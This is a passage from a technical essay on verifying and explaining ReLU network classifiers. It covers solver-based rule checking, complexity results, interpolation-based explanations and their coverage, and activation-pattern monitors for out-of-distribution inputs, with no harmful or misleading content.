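The usual tool is an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), which can combine "and", "or" and "not" with linear inequalities. For the two-input example, the constraints come in three groups:

- **The network:** h1 equals x1 − 0.5 if that is positive and 0 otherwise, h2 does the same with x2, and the score s is h1 + h2.
- **The input domain:** x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1.
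- **The disagreement:** either the formula is true and s is at most 0.125, or the formula is false and s exceeds 0.125.

Suppose the formula is "A or B" and the solver first tries the case where the x1 unit is active and the x2 unit is not. Then A is true and s equals x1 − 0.5, so the formula and the classifier disagree if x1 is at most 0.625. The point (0.55, 0.2) satisfies every constraint, so it refutes "A or B".

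For the exact formula, "x1 exceeds 0.625, or x2 exceeds 0.625, or x1 + x2 exceeds 1.125", the solver must find a contradiction in all four cells. In cell 10, for example, the network and the formula both give yes when x1 is above 0.625. When x1 is at most 0.625, both give no. The formula is false there because x2 is at most 0.5, so the sum is at most 1.125. The network and the formula also agree throughout the other three cells, and the proof needs no data from any cell.

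The solver's answer does not measure fidelity. "A and B" fails the same check, for example at (0.9, 0.1), and the two refutations do not show which formula has the higher fidelity. Narrower questions can provide some of this information. When asked for a point where "A or B" is true and s is zero or less, the solver proves that there is none. It also proves that the network never gives yes where "A or B" is false. Every error of "A or B" is therefore a mistaken yes with a score between 0 and the threshold.

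For a single rule, the third group contains only the requirement that the rule's condition holds and the network gives another class. If there is no solution, the rule is sound. Restrictions on which inputs are possible, such as excluding never-married husbands, belong in the second group.

Like the exact constructions, these proofs usually ignore rounding. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, note that solvers can also model a computer's rounded arithmetic, but that sound solving is then much harder. The choice of encoding also affects speed. Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha (2025) compare encodings in *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability* because logic-based methods scale poorly.

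### Why the check is hard

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) shows that deciding whether a set of rules holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. The result applies to three main types of rule: propositional rules, which combine tests on single attributes; oblique rules, which combine tests on weighted sums; and M-of-N rules, which have conditions such as "at least three of these five tests hold".

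A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. A co-NP problem is co-NP-complete if every other problem in co-NP can be translated into it. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves co-NP-complete problems quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Wurm uses a certificate for a broken rule to show that rule checking is in co-NP. The certificate lists which hidden units are active at the counterexample and which side of each of the rule's borders that point is on. Once these are fixed, the network is linear and every remaining condition is a linear inequality, so a linear program can quickly decide whether some point satisfies them all. For "A or B", the certificate would be "x1 unit active, x2 unit inactive, A true, B false, score at most 0.125". The linear program then has to find a point with x1 above 0.5 and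 at most 0.625, and x2 at most 0.5.

The other half of the proof shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3SAT instance is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", each with three plain or negated variables, and the task is to decide whether all the clauses can be true at once. Wurm turns the list into a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable:

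1. For each input x, hidden units compute f(2x − 1), which stands for the variable, and f(1 − 2x), which stands for its negation. Here f cuts values off below 0 and above 1, which a few ReLU units can do. At most one of the two values is positive.
2. For each clause, further units add up the values of its three members and apply f again.
3. With q clauses, the output is ReLU(sum of the clause values − (q − 1)).

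The output reaches 1 only if every clause value is 1. Each clause then has at least one member with a positive value, and making those members true satisfies every clause. If no assignment satisfies every clause, then at every input some clause value is 0, so the output is 0 everywhere. The rule "the output is below 1 for all inputs between 0 and 1" therefore holds exactly when the clauses cannot all be true.

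With a threshold of 0.5, this network becomes a classifier, and checking the formula "no for every input" against it amounts to solving 3SAT. No formula is shorter than that, so the difficulty comes from the network, and shortening an explanation doesn't make it easy to check. Wurm proves the same result for simpler networks, made of on-off units whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1.

Co-NP-completeness describes the worst case, and small networks can be manageable. One way to check them is to run a linear program for each activation pattern and each combination of the rule's tests. A network with 20 units and five inputs has at most 21,700 patterns, which is little work for a computer. One with 50 units and 13 inputs, the size of a heart-attack classifier discussed below, can have up to 527 billion. Solvers discard many patterns at once instead of listing them, but they aren't guaranteed to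 finish in a reasonable time.

### Rule sets that are consistent and exhaustive

Wurm also asks whether a set of rules that does not refer to a particular network is consistent and whether it is exhaustive. The set is consistent if at least one network satisfies all the rules, and exhaustive if the rules allow at most one output for each input. For a network with one input x, the rules "if x ≤ 0, the output is 0" and "if x ≥ 0, the output is 0" are consistent and exhaustive, since only the constant zero function satisfies them. Without the second rule, the set is still consistent but no longer exhaustive, because ReLU(x) also satisfies the first rule.

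If a solver has shown that every rule in a set is sound for a network, the set must be consistent, because the network satisfies all of them. The set might still not be exhaustive. For example, the sound rules "if neither A nor B, then no" and "if x1 exceeds 0.625, then yes" leave part of the square undecided.

Deciding consistency is co-NP-hard for all three types of rule, meaning at least as difficult as any problem in co-NP, and so is deciding exhaustiveness. Wurm proves no matching upper bound and leaves open how much harder consistency might be. Both proofs again start from 3SAT. For consistency, one rule requires an output of 0 everywhere, while others require an output of 1 at every corner of the cube where all the clauses are true. A network can satisfy all these rules only if there is no such corner. For exhaustiveness, the rules fix the output at 0 except where a satisfying assignment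 leaves it free.

If gaps separate the rules' conditions, and each conclusion allows at least one output, then a ReLU network can satisfy all the rules by changing its output inside the gaps. Without gaps, this may be impossible. For example, no ReLU network outputs 0 for every negative x and 1 for every positive x, because its output is continuous. Rules about direction, such as "a higher income never lowers the score", are always consistent but never exhaustive, because every constant function satisfies them.

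### A theorem about constant functions

Wurm also proves that any network obeying a finite set of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules computes a constant function if the rule set is both consistent and exhaustive. At first, this seems to rule out complete explanations.

The proof supposes that the network is not constant and builds a different network that obeys the same rules. Because the original ReLU network is not constant, it has a region where its output is linear with a nonzero slope. This region contains a box small enough that each rule's condition holds either everywhere in it or nowhere. The second network matches the original outside the box. For inputs in the box, it first shifts each one slightly in a direction that changes the output, with no shift at the edges, and then applies the original network. Every output it gives there is one that the original network produces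 somewhere in the box, so no rule is broken. Since two different functions obey the rules, the set of rules is not exhaustive.

In the two-input network, the score is x1 − 0.5 throughout the box where x1 runs from 0.75 to 0.85 and x2 from 0.15 to 0.25. At the centre, (0.8, 0.2), Wurm's construction shifts x1 by 0.025, which raises the score from 0.3 to 0.325. A rule that applies throughout the box must allow every score between 0.25 and 0.35, so it allows the new one. A rule that read "the score is x1 − 0.5" would forbid the change, but conclusions in Wurm's framework may refer only to the output.

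Both 0.3 and 0.325 exceed the threshold of 0.125, however, so the network's decision is the same before and after the change. The proof depends on an output that varies continuously with a nonzero slope, whereas a decision is constant except where it jumps. Wurm defines "classifying" networks, whose outputs are only zeros and ones, and proves several other results for them as well, but he states this theorem for ReLU networks without mentioning classifying networks.

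The theorem does not appear to extend to decisions, and the two-input example suggests that it cannot. The rules "if the exact formula is true, then yes" and "if it is false, then no" are finite in number and oblique, and they determine the decision at every point, even though the classifier is not constant. A finite set of rules can therefore fully describe a classifier's decisions, but with rules of these types it cannot reproduce a score that varies with the input. This matters if the user sees the score itself, for example as a percentage risk.

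### Space Explanations

A complete formula may be too long to read, and a solver may never finish checking it. A weaker goal is a sound rule that applies to a given input and to as many others as possible. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) compute such rules with Craig interpolation, a technique from program verification. A space explanation of a class is any formula that implies the class, which makes it the condition of a sound rule.

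Suppose two formulas P and Q cannot both be true. A Craig interpolant of P and Q is a third formula I with three properties:

- P implies I.
- I and Q cannot both be true.
- I uses only variables that occur in both P and Q.

To explain why the two-input network gives yes at (0.9, 0.2), the method proceeds as follows.

1. Let P be the input itself, "x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.2".
2. Let Q be the encoding of the network and the domain, together with the statement that the class is not yes, which here means s ≤ 0.125.
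3. Have the solver prove that P and Q cannot both be true. One proof runs like this: h1 is never less than x1 − 0.5 and h2 is never negative, so s ≤ 0.125 forces x1 to be at most 0.625, but P sets x1 to 0.9.
4. Read an interpolant off the proof, such as "x1 exceeds 0.625".

The first property ensures that the original input satisfies this formula. The second makes the formula sound, since no input that satisfies it can be classified as "no". The third keeps the hidden units out of the formula, because P mentions only x1 and x2. Although the method started from a single point, the formula covers 37.5% of the square, including parts of cells 10 and 11.

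The same proof yields several interpolants. P implies that x1 is at least 0.9, and Q implies that x1 is at most 0.625, so any cut-off from 0.625 to 0.9 separates them. Labbaf and colleagues name their variants by logical strength, where a stronger formula is true of fewer inputs. In this example, "strong" would give "x1 is at least 0.9", which covers 10% of the square. "Weak" would give "x1 exceeds 0.625", which covers 37.5%, and "mid" would put the cut-off halfway, at 0.7625, which covers 23.75%. All three are sound.

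Earlier solver-based methods produced abductive explanations, which hold some attributes at exactly their original values and let the others vary. Finding one takes a separate query for each attribute, whereas finding an interpolant takes a single query. An interpolant can also contain weighted sums, so it can follow a slanted border, such as one that trades off age against cholesterol.

### Three data sets

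Labbaf and colleagues tested the method on 303 patients for heart-attack risk, 50 inputs for obesity level and 50 MNIST images of handwritten digits. The table gives averages per explanation. Formula size is the number of equations and inequalities. "Weaker" is a fifth variant that goes beyond "weak".

| | Heart attack | Obesity | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 13 | 15 | 784 |
| Classes | 2 | 7 | 10 |
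| Units in each hidden layer | 50 | 10, 20, 10 | 200 |
| Time, "weak" | 0.04 s | 0.30 s | 10.42 s |
| Size, "strong" | 51.0 | 45.8 | 209.0 |
| Size, "weak" | 51.0 | 46.1 | 209.0 |
| Size, "weaker" | 198.2 | 64.1 | 67,330.6 |

The proofs were quick, but a doctor asking why the network rated a patient high-risk would receive about 51 inequalities. Labbaf and colleagues list this among their lessons and recommend removing inequalities that the proof does not need. For the strong variant on the heart data, full reduction cut the average number of inequalities from 51.0 to 3.8 and raised the time from 0.04 to 16.77 seconds. It also widened the explanations, since a formula with fewer conditions is true of more inputs. On the other two data sets, full reduction exceeded the two-hour limit for the whole set of inputs. On the digits, partial reduction also ran out of time for all but one variant.

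The exception was "stronger", the narrowest of the five, which left every attribute fixed at its original value on all three data sets. Its explanations only restated the input, so they were sound by definition but useless for predicting the classifier's output on any other input.

Running time also grew with network depth. Labbaf and colleagues compared their interpolation-based tool with VeriX, which computes abductive explanations, on digit networks with one to four hidden layers of 50 units. VeriX slowed down moderately as they added layers, and interpolation slowed down more. When they enlarged the images from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, VeriX's time rose steeply, while interpolation's stayed fairly stable.

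### How much of the space one explanation covers

In a 2026 follow-up, *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks*, Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues measured coverage for the heart-attack network. They drew points uniformly from the 13-dimensional space of attribute values and calculated the share that satisfied each explanation. They did the same for two-dimensional slices, where two attributes vary and the other eleven stay fixed.

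| Variant | Average share of the full space | Roughly one point in | Average share of a slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.0000077 | 130,000 | 0 |
| Mid | 0.000344 | 2,900 | 0.34 |
| Weak | 0.0035 | 290 | 0.49 |

These are estimates from samples. For the mid variant, the average error was 15% of the value with 100,000 points, 7% with a million and 1% with ten million. Leopardi and colleagues report similar errors for the other variants, but these are hard to reconcile with the tiny volume of the strong variant's explanations. Of ten million points, only about 77 would land in a strong explanation of average size, so chance alone would produce an error of about 11%. With 100,000 points, fewer than one would be expected to land there. Averaging over 303 patients offsets much of this error, so the order of magnitude is probably right.

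Each of these formulas is always correct about the network where it applies, but it covers almost none of the input space by volume. This is hard to see in the two-attribute slices, where a weak explanation fills about half of the plane on average, although it fills only 0.35% of the full space.

Part of the reason is the number of dimensions. A box that spans 65% of the range of each of 13 attributes has a volume of 0.65^13, or about 0.37% of the space. The average weak explanation covers about as much of the space as this box, and the average mid one about as much as a box that spans 54% of each range. Such boxes contain a tiny share of all possible combinations of attribute values, but they are much wider in each direction than a tiny neighbourhood around one patient.

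Joining explanations of the same class with "or" gives a result that is still sound. Even if none overlapped, the 303 strong explanations together would cover at most 0.23% of the space, and the 303 mid ones at most 10.4%. For the weak variant the sum is 106%, so the average volumes alone set no useful limit. Explanations of similar patients probably overlap a lot, but Leopardi and colleagues do not report the volume of the union. They also do not report volumes for reduced explanations, which could be larger.

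### How many patients an explanation covers

For a doctor, the share of patients an explanation covers matters more than the share of the input space it covers, and the two can differ widely. If patients cluster, an explanation centred on one of them could cover many others even if it covers only a small volume of the space.

The volume estimate adds to the difference by treating every attribute as continuous, even discrete ones. The heart data, for example, include a code for the type of chest pain, which takes only a few values. An explanation that fixes this code has zero volume, however many patients share the code. Leopardi and colleagues report that many strong explanations have zero volume because they fix some attribute to a single value. In the earlier experiments, strong explanations left about 3% of attributes fixed, or one attribute for every two or three explanations. Some explanations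 with a fixed attribute may cover a fair number of patients.

No published figure shows how many real cases these explanations cover. Labbaf and colleagues write that their explanations "often cover many sample points at once", but give no count, and Leopardi and colleagues report only volumes. Counting would be easy, because testing each of the 303 explanations on each of the 303 patients takes 91,809 evaluations of a formula and no solver. Patients who were in neither the training data nor the set of explained cases would provide a better test. Until someone does this, the coverage of real cases could be anywhere from almost nothing to a large share. The coverage figures for Anchors cannot replace this count, because they come from other data and from rules without a proof.

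### Larger networks in 2026

Two papers from 2026 extend formal explanations to larger networks. One of them, *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), replaces the exact encoding with linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output. If the bounds guarantee a class, the network will predict that class, but the bounds may be too loose to prove some guarantees that are true. Using bounds allows the method to run on graphics processors, and it produced explanations for a ResNet, a deep image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

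FAME looks for pixels that can vary without changing the class. Testing each pixel separately is not enough to free several at once, because two inputs that are harmless alone can change the class together. In the two-input example, the inputs start at (0.5, 0.5) and can each vary by 0.1. Raising only one input to 0.6 gives a score of 0.1 and the answer no, but raising both gives 0.2 and the answer yes. FAME therefore adds up the largest effect that each pixel in a group could have on the bounds, and frees the whole group only if the total cannot change the class.

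The guarantee covers only images in which the pixels in the explanation have exactly their original values and the freed pixels stay within a set distance of theirs. Hardly any other photograph will meet these conditions, so the explanation shows which pixels, when held fixed, keep one decision unchanged under small changes to the others, but it is of almost no help in predicting the classifier's decision on another image.

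Kolárik and colleagues, from the same group as Space Explanations, keep the exact encoding and still allow weighted sums, but speed up the solver with the activation pattern of the input they want to explain. In one version, the solver tries that pattern first, which cannot affect correctness. In another, "Fix-all", the encoding allows only that pattern, so the method then adds the pattern's inequalities to the formula to keep the explanation sound for the full network.

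One example is a network with three inputs, each between 0 and 4. One hidden unit receives 2x1 + x3 and the other receives x2 − x1 − x3, and the network gives class 1 when the first unit's output is at least four times the second's. At (1, 1, 3) only the first unit is active. The class is always 1 when this is the case, so the inequalities that define this activation pattern, 2x1 + x3 > 0 and x2 ≤ x1 + x3, are enough for an explanation. They hold on 83.3% of the input cube. The network gives class 1 on 91.1% of the cube, and the 7.8% that the explanation misses lies where both units are active.

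Kolárik and colleagues trained networks with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 units on three image data sets, and with up to eight such layers on two medical data sets. They explained 100 inputs for each, with a limit of 5 to 15 minutes per explanation. On the heart-attack data, the 2025 method never finished on networks with more than four layers. Fix-all was the fastest of their versions on the medical data and on traffic signs, but ran out of time on deeper networks for digits and CIFAR-10. A hybrid, which leaves free only the units that switch when a small disturbance changes the class, usually came first or second. Some of the formulas still take up hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX.

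Kolárik and colleagues compared explanations with one another and did not report volumes or counts of real cases. They used the strong variant on heart-attack networks with one to four layers. Each patient's explanation from the version that only tries the pattern first lay entirely inside that patient's Fix-all explanation. They conclude that fixing the pattern does not make explanations less general.

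A Fix-all explanation includes the inequalities of the patient's activation pattern, so it cannot extend beyond the patient's own partition cell, except across the borders of any units that the method left unfixed because their input was almost zero. An explanation that lies inside a Fix-all explanation is confined in the same way. The comparison therefore also shows, though they do not say so, that the solver did not extend these explanations into neighbouring cells for any patient in this test, although it was free to.

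## Formulas that cover only some cells, and how far to trust them

A Fix-all explanation covers only one partition cell, and Schmitt's formulas for blood donors cover five. For an input outside the covered cells, such an explanation either gives no answer or gives one that its derivation does not support. How much this matters depends on how many inputs fall outside those cells and how the network classifies them.

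### Four ways to count cells

"Five cells" means little until one knows how many there are in total, and there is more than one total to choose from:

- possible activation patterns, of which a network with l hidden units has 2^l
- existing cells, which contain at least one permitted input
- occupied cells, which contain at least one training example
- covered cells, from which the explanation takes its formula

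| Network | Possible patterns | Existing cells | Occupied cells | Covered cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input example, formula read off the training data | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Schmitt's banknotes | 8 | 4 to 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Schmitt's blood donors | 32 | 6 to 32 | at least 6 | 5 |

None of these counts gives the share of inputs that an explanation covers. In the blood-donor network, the five covered cells are 16% of the possible patterns but contain 305 of the 356 people, or 85.7%. Schmitt does not report what share of the input space they fill. A program could estimate it with little computation by drawing points at random and noting which units each one activates. As with fidelity, 738 uniform points would be enough for a margin of five percentage points.

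### Finding the cells that exist

Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, find the existing cells by crossing from each one to its neighbours. For a network with one hidden layer, the search runs as follows:

1. Take any input and compute its activation pattern.
2. Switch one unit in the pattern, from active to inactive or the reverse, and use a linear program to test whether any input satisfies the resulting inequalities. If one does, the new pattern belongs to a neighbouring cell.
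3. Repeat this for every unit, and put the new cells in a queue.
4. Take the next cell from the queue and do the same, skipping patterns already tested, until the queue is empty.

In the two-input example, a search from the training point (0.1, 0.2) begins in cell 00. Switching one unit leads to cell 10 or 01, and then switching the other leads to cell 11. The search therefore finds both unoccupied cells, 10 and 01, before it reaches 11, the second occupied cell.

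Xu and colleagues prove that the search finds every existing cell. A straight line between two cells crosses only the borders of units on which the cells differ, and it crosses each of those borders once. (If it meets two borders at the same point, shifting its ends slightly separates the crossings.) The cells along the line therefore form a chain of neighbours, so the search can always get from one end to the other. Random sampling, by contrast, can miss small cells.

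One of Xu and colleagues' examples is a network with 20 hidden units and two inputs between −1 and 1. It has 1,048,576 possible patterns, but only 91 cells in the input square. Each cell has at most 20 neighbours, so the search solves at most 91 × 20 = 1,820 linear programs. For deeper networks, they first find the cells of the first layer and then search inside each one, where the second layer's borders are straight. A network with layers of 10 and 5 units had 20 first-layer cells and 41 cells in all, out of 32,768 possible patterns.

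The method becomes impractical when there are many cells, and in the worst case the work doubles with each added unit. Xu and colleagues therefore restrict larger networks to a small region and ignore every unit whose border does not cross it. They used this to check three safety properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which produce collision-avoidance advice for unmanned aircraft and have five inputs and 300 hidden units each. For two of the properties, the search found a violation in the first cell for every network that had one. For the third, it found most violations within 10,000 cells.

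They also searched around single images of handwritten digits, using a network with layers of 40 and 20 units. Each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by at most 0.05. For some images, the search passed through more than 10,000 cells before it found one in which the class changed. A small neighbourhood of one image can therefore contain thousands of cells, so a training set of 60,000 images could occupy only a tiny share of the cells around its images.

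Schmitt's networks need a further check, because their inputs are minterm values and not every combination of minterm values can occur. Suppose one unit is active when the value of "neither" exceeds 0.4 and another when the value of "both" exceeds 0.4. The minterm values 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5 add up to 1 and activate both units, so a linear program would find that the cell exists. But "both" is x1·x2 and "neither" is (1 − x1)(1 − x2). If the first exceeds 0.4, the second is below 0.14, so no values of x1 and x2 activate both units. For these networks, the search therefore gives an upper limit on the number of cells that real inputs can reach.

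### From coverage to fidelity

Let C be the share of inputs in the covered cells, f the formula's fidelity within them, and g its fidelity everywhere else. The overall fidelity is C·f + (1 − C)·g. If nothing is known about g, it could be anything from 0 to 1, and therefore

C·f ≤ overall fidelity ≤ C·f + 1 − C.

For the two-input network under the uniform distribution, the occupied cells cover C = 50% of the probability, and fidelity within them is f = 98.4%, so overall fidelity lies between 49.2% and 99.2%. The formulas "A and B" and "A or B" have overall fidelities of 61.7% and 86.7%, both within these limits. Higher fidelity in the occupied cells would shift the interval but not narrow it, because its width is always 1 − C.

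The interval for the same two formulas is much narrower if the inputs come from the source described earlier, which puts only 2% of them in cells 10 and 01. C is then 98%, and overall fidelity lies between 96.5% and 98.5%. A user who expects such inputs can ignore the two empty cells for most purposes. But if those cells become ten times as common, C drops to 80% and the lower limit to about 79%.

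For the blood donors, C is 85.7% of the training data. Overall fidelity on these 356 people could be that low even if the formulas matched the network perfectly in the five covered cells. The figure for new people is harder to state. Schmitt chose the cells partly because many of the 356 fell into them, so the share of new people there could well be lower. The share would also differ in a population with a different mix of donors and non-donors.

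Anyone with access to the network can estimate C by running it on fresh inputs and counting how many fall in covered cells, and can estimate g by comparing the formula with the network on inputs from the uncovered cells. An error in g is multiplied by 1 − C, so it has a smaller effect on overall fidelity. If C is 50%, knowing g to within five points gives overall fidelity to within 2.5 points, provided C and f are known. The interval from 49.2% to 99.2% applies only when nobody has tested the formula outside the covered cells.

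### Reasons for leaving cells out

Schmitt discounts any cell that does not contain training examples of both classes. In the two-input example, this criterion leaves no cells to explain, even though the network classifies all four examples correctly. Cells 10 and 01 are empty, cell 00 contains only examples labelled no, and cell 11 contains only examples labelled yes.

The banknote network comes close to this. The criterion keeps only one cell, which contains three notes and which Schmitt had already chosen in 2024 for another reason. C is then 0.25% of the training data.

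A network can separate classes within a cell, where the threshold gives some inputs a yes and others a no, or between cells, where nearly every input in one cell gets a yes and nearly every input in another gets a no. For 1,217 of the 1,220 banknotes, the activation pattern alone determines the class. A criterion that discards cells with only one class therefore removes the information that accounts for almost all of this network's success.

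A cell can contain a decision boundary even if its training examples all share a class. Cell 11 does, since the network gives no at (0.55, 0.55) although both training points in the cell have the label yes. In a one-output network, two linear programs can check any cell for a boundary by finding its lowest and highest scores. If both scores are on the same side of the threshold, the network gives one decision throughout the cell, and a single sound rule can replace the cell's formula. Of the four cells in the two-input network, only cell 00 meets this condition. For the 91 cells in the example by Xu and colleagues, the check would take 182 linear programs.

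The case for dropping empty cells is stronger when they are far from all the data. Xu and colleagues argue that a network may extrapolate badly there, so people often consider those cells unreliable. Although this is a reason to distrust the network's decisions in those cells, it is not a good reason to omit them from an explanation, because the network will still classify an unusual patient who falls in one, and a doctor may need to know how.

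A cell can be close to the data and be empty only because there are too few training examples to fill every cell. Two networks that learn the same function can also have different numbers of cells, depending on how they were trained.

### One Boolean rule, three cells or eight

*Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network* shows this in a simulation with the rule "(v1 and v3) or (v2 and not v3)". The network had two hidden layers, of four and two units, and was trained on 100,000 simulated examples, or about a hundred for each of the 1,024 possible inputs if all were equally likely.

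The network produced the three activation patterns mentioned earlier when trained with a penalty on hidden-unit activity. In one, every unit was inactive and the answer was no. The other two corresponded to the two halves of the rule. The weight of v2 was zero in the cell for "v1 and v3", and the weight of v1 was zero in the cell for "v2 and not v3". Without the penalty, the network still solved the task but used eight patterns, one for each combination of v1, v2 and v3.

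Suppose all 0/1 inputs are equally likely and an explanation covers the two largest cells. In the network with three patterns, the no cell has 50% of the inputs and each yes cell has 25%, so C is 75%. In the network with eight patterns, every cell has 12.5%, so C is 25%. The two networks classify all 1,024 inputs identically, so C differs only because they divide the inputs into cells differently. This is another reason to report the share of inputs an explanation covers rather than the number of cells.

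In both of the experiment's networks, every cell has only one label, so Schmitt's criterion would remove them all. Yet the weights in the two yes cells showed how the rule was built.

A second experiment in the same paper used data on Titanic passengers. The network was 77% accurate and again had three occupied cells. The largest held about 80% of the passengers. Another held 4%, all third-class men whom the network predicted would die, and the last held 16%, all first-class women whom it predicted would survive. Greater age raised the predicted chance of survival in the cell for first-class women and lowered it in the other two. A reader who wanted only the decisions could replace the women's cell with the rule "first-class women survive", but a formula taken from the largest cell would mislead someone who wanted to know how age affects the score.

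### What to do with an input in an uncovered cell

When a new input falls in an uncovered cell, a program can withhold the explanation, compute a formula for that cell, or apply a formula from another cell. The table compares these three responses for the two-input network under the uniform distribution. In each case, the program uses the exact linear functions for cells 00 and 11 and applies the response in the first column to inputs in cells 10 and 01.

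| Response in cells 10 and 01 | Share of the square with an answer | Agreement in cells 10 and 01 | Fidelity where there is an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the explanation | 50% | no answers | 100% |
| Compute the cell's own function | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Apply the function from cell 11 | 100% | 53.1% | 76.6% |
| Apply the function from cell 00 | 100% | 25% | 62.5% |

Computing the missing function is best here, and in a network with one hidden layer it only requires adding up the maps of the active units. A program can do this for each input as it arrives, without listing all the cells.

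Turning the new map into logic expressions can increase the rounding error. Suppose someone has explained only cells 10 and 01, whose weights run from −0.5 to 0.5. With two bits, the rounding error is at most 0.125. In cell 11 the weights run from −1 to 1, so rounding them directly with two bits raises the limit to 0.25. Adding the rounded maps of the two units gives the same limit, since each can contribute an error of 0.125. In either case, one extra bit brings the limit back to 0.125.

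Giving every uncovered input its own formula mainly burdens the reader, who faces a growing collection of formulas and may never form an overall picture of the classifier. This makes it tempting to reuse a formula from a similar cell.

For a network with one hidden layer, one can calculate exactly how far off a borrowed formula's score will be. Neighbouring cells differ in one unit, and their scores differ by that unit's input times its output weight. In cell 10, the formula from cell 11 is therefore off by x2 − 0.5. The error is zero on the border between the cells and grows with distance from it. At (0.9, 0.4), the borrowed score is 0.3 instead of 0.4, and the answer is still yes. At (0.9, 0.1), it is 0 instead of 0.4, which changes the answer to no.

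Schmitt's banknote formula, borrowed in this way, was 2 points less accurate than the network. That figure measures the loss only in the occupied cells.

Deeper networks make it harder to tell which cells are similar. A common measure is the Hamming distance, the number of units whose state differs between two patterns. With one hidden layer, this distance never shrinks along a straight line away from a cell, but with more layers it can. *The Space Between* (2025) illustrates this with two regions that are closer to each other in Hamming distance than either is to a region between them.

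For example, the one-input function g from earlier rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0. Suppose the network also has two second-layer units, one active when g exceeds 0.5 and the other when g exceeds 0.6. At x = 0.2 and x = 0.8, g is 0.4 and both units are inactive. The patterns at these inputs differ only in the first-layer unit that switches on at x = 0.5, so their distance is 1. At x = 0.4, g is 0.8 and both units are active, so the distance is 2 from x = 0.2 and 3 from x = 0.8. A program that ranked cells by how similar their patterns are to the one at x = 0.2 would put the cell at x = 0.8 ahead of the cell at x = 0.4, although x = 0.4 is the closer input. The program should therefore test a borrowed formula against the network before using it.

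### Monitors for unseen activation patterns

Engineers have built monitors that raise a warning when a network receives an input unlike its training data. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) use activation patterns to do this. After training, they run the training images through the network again and record the pattern of one layer near the output for each correctly classified image, keeping a separate list for each class. When a new image arrives, the monitor checks whether its pattern is on the list for the class the network predicts.

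Requiring an exact match is often too strict, so the monitor can also accept patterns within a chosen Hamming distance of a listed pattern. Cheng and colleagues tested several distances on a handwritten-digit classifier whose last hidden layer has 40 units. The last column is calculated from their figures and the classifier's overall error rate of 1.19%.

| Accepted distance | Validation images flagged | Flagged images the network misclassified | Share of all errors flagged |
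|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

At a distance of 2, the monitor rarely gives warnings, and those it gives are more likely to be right, but it misses 84% of the network's errors. For an explanation that covers only some cells, the 7.66% in the first row is the most useful figure. About one in thirteen validation images had a pattern in this layer that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class had produced, even though the validation and training images presumably came from the same source. The share of new images in unoccupied cells is probably much higher, because it also depends on the 560 units in the network's other fully connected layers and on those in its convolutional layers.

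Cheng and colleagues also built a monitor for stop signs in a traffic-sign classifier, watching 21 of the 84 units in one layer. When the monitor required an exact match, it flagged 32.92% of images. When it accepted a distance of up to 3, it flagged 4.58%, and the network had misclassified 54.54% of those. These percentages are consistent with a set of 240 images. In that case, 54.54% means 6 of 11 flagged images, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%.

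These error rates concern the network's mistakes about the true label. A monitor can detect without error whether an input is in a covered cell, because running the network reveals every unit's state, but it must check all the hidden units and accept only exact matches. If it also accepts nearby patterns, it can miss inputs outside the covered cells. In the two-input network, a monitor with an accepted distance of 1 raises no alarm anywhere in cells 10 and 01, where "A and B" is wrong about 75% of inputs. In a layer of 40 units, an accepted distance of 2 admits as many as 820 unseen patterns for each recorded one.

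Later monitors often record more than the on-off pattern. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes one that stores each unit's lowest and highest values on the training data. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes one that selects units whose values are always positive or always negative for a class, and warns if too many of them go beyond their recorded bounds.

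*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) combines activation patterns with ranges. The method groups the training examples of each class by the Hamming distance between their activation patterns, then records the range of every unit's input in each group. To score a new example, it counts the units whose inputs fall outside the ranges for each group of the predicted class, and takes the lowest count.

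In the two-input network, the two yes examples form a group in which the first unit's input runs from 0.2 to 0.4 and the second's from 0.3 to 0.4. At (0.8, 0.1), in the empty cell 10, the second unit is out of range and the score is 1. At (0.95, 0.95), both units are out of range and the score is 2, even though the point shares a cell, and therefore a linear function, with training points. The method of Yahiaoui and colleagues detects distance from the data, which helps in deciding whether to trust the network. A cell's exact formula, however, is valid throughout the cell, even far from the training examples.

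The same caution applies to very low published error rates. *HAct* (Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, 2023) uses histograms of the values in a network's layers and reports a true-positive rate of 95% with 0.03% false positives on standard image benchmarks. Those benchmarks test whether a detector can tell a network's usual kind of image from other kinds, but even an image of the usual kind can fall in a cell that no one has written a formula for.

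Cheng and colleagues point out that frequent monitor warnings can also indicate a shift in the data. If the monitor warns exactly when an input falls outside the covered cells, its warning rate estimates 1 − C for current inputs. If that rate rose from 2% to 20%, the guaranteed overall fidelity of an explanation that matches the network 98% of the time within its cells would fall from about 96% to about 78%.

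### Whether people notice where a rule stops

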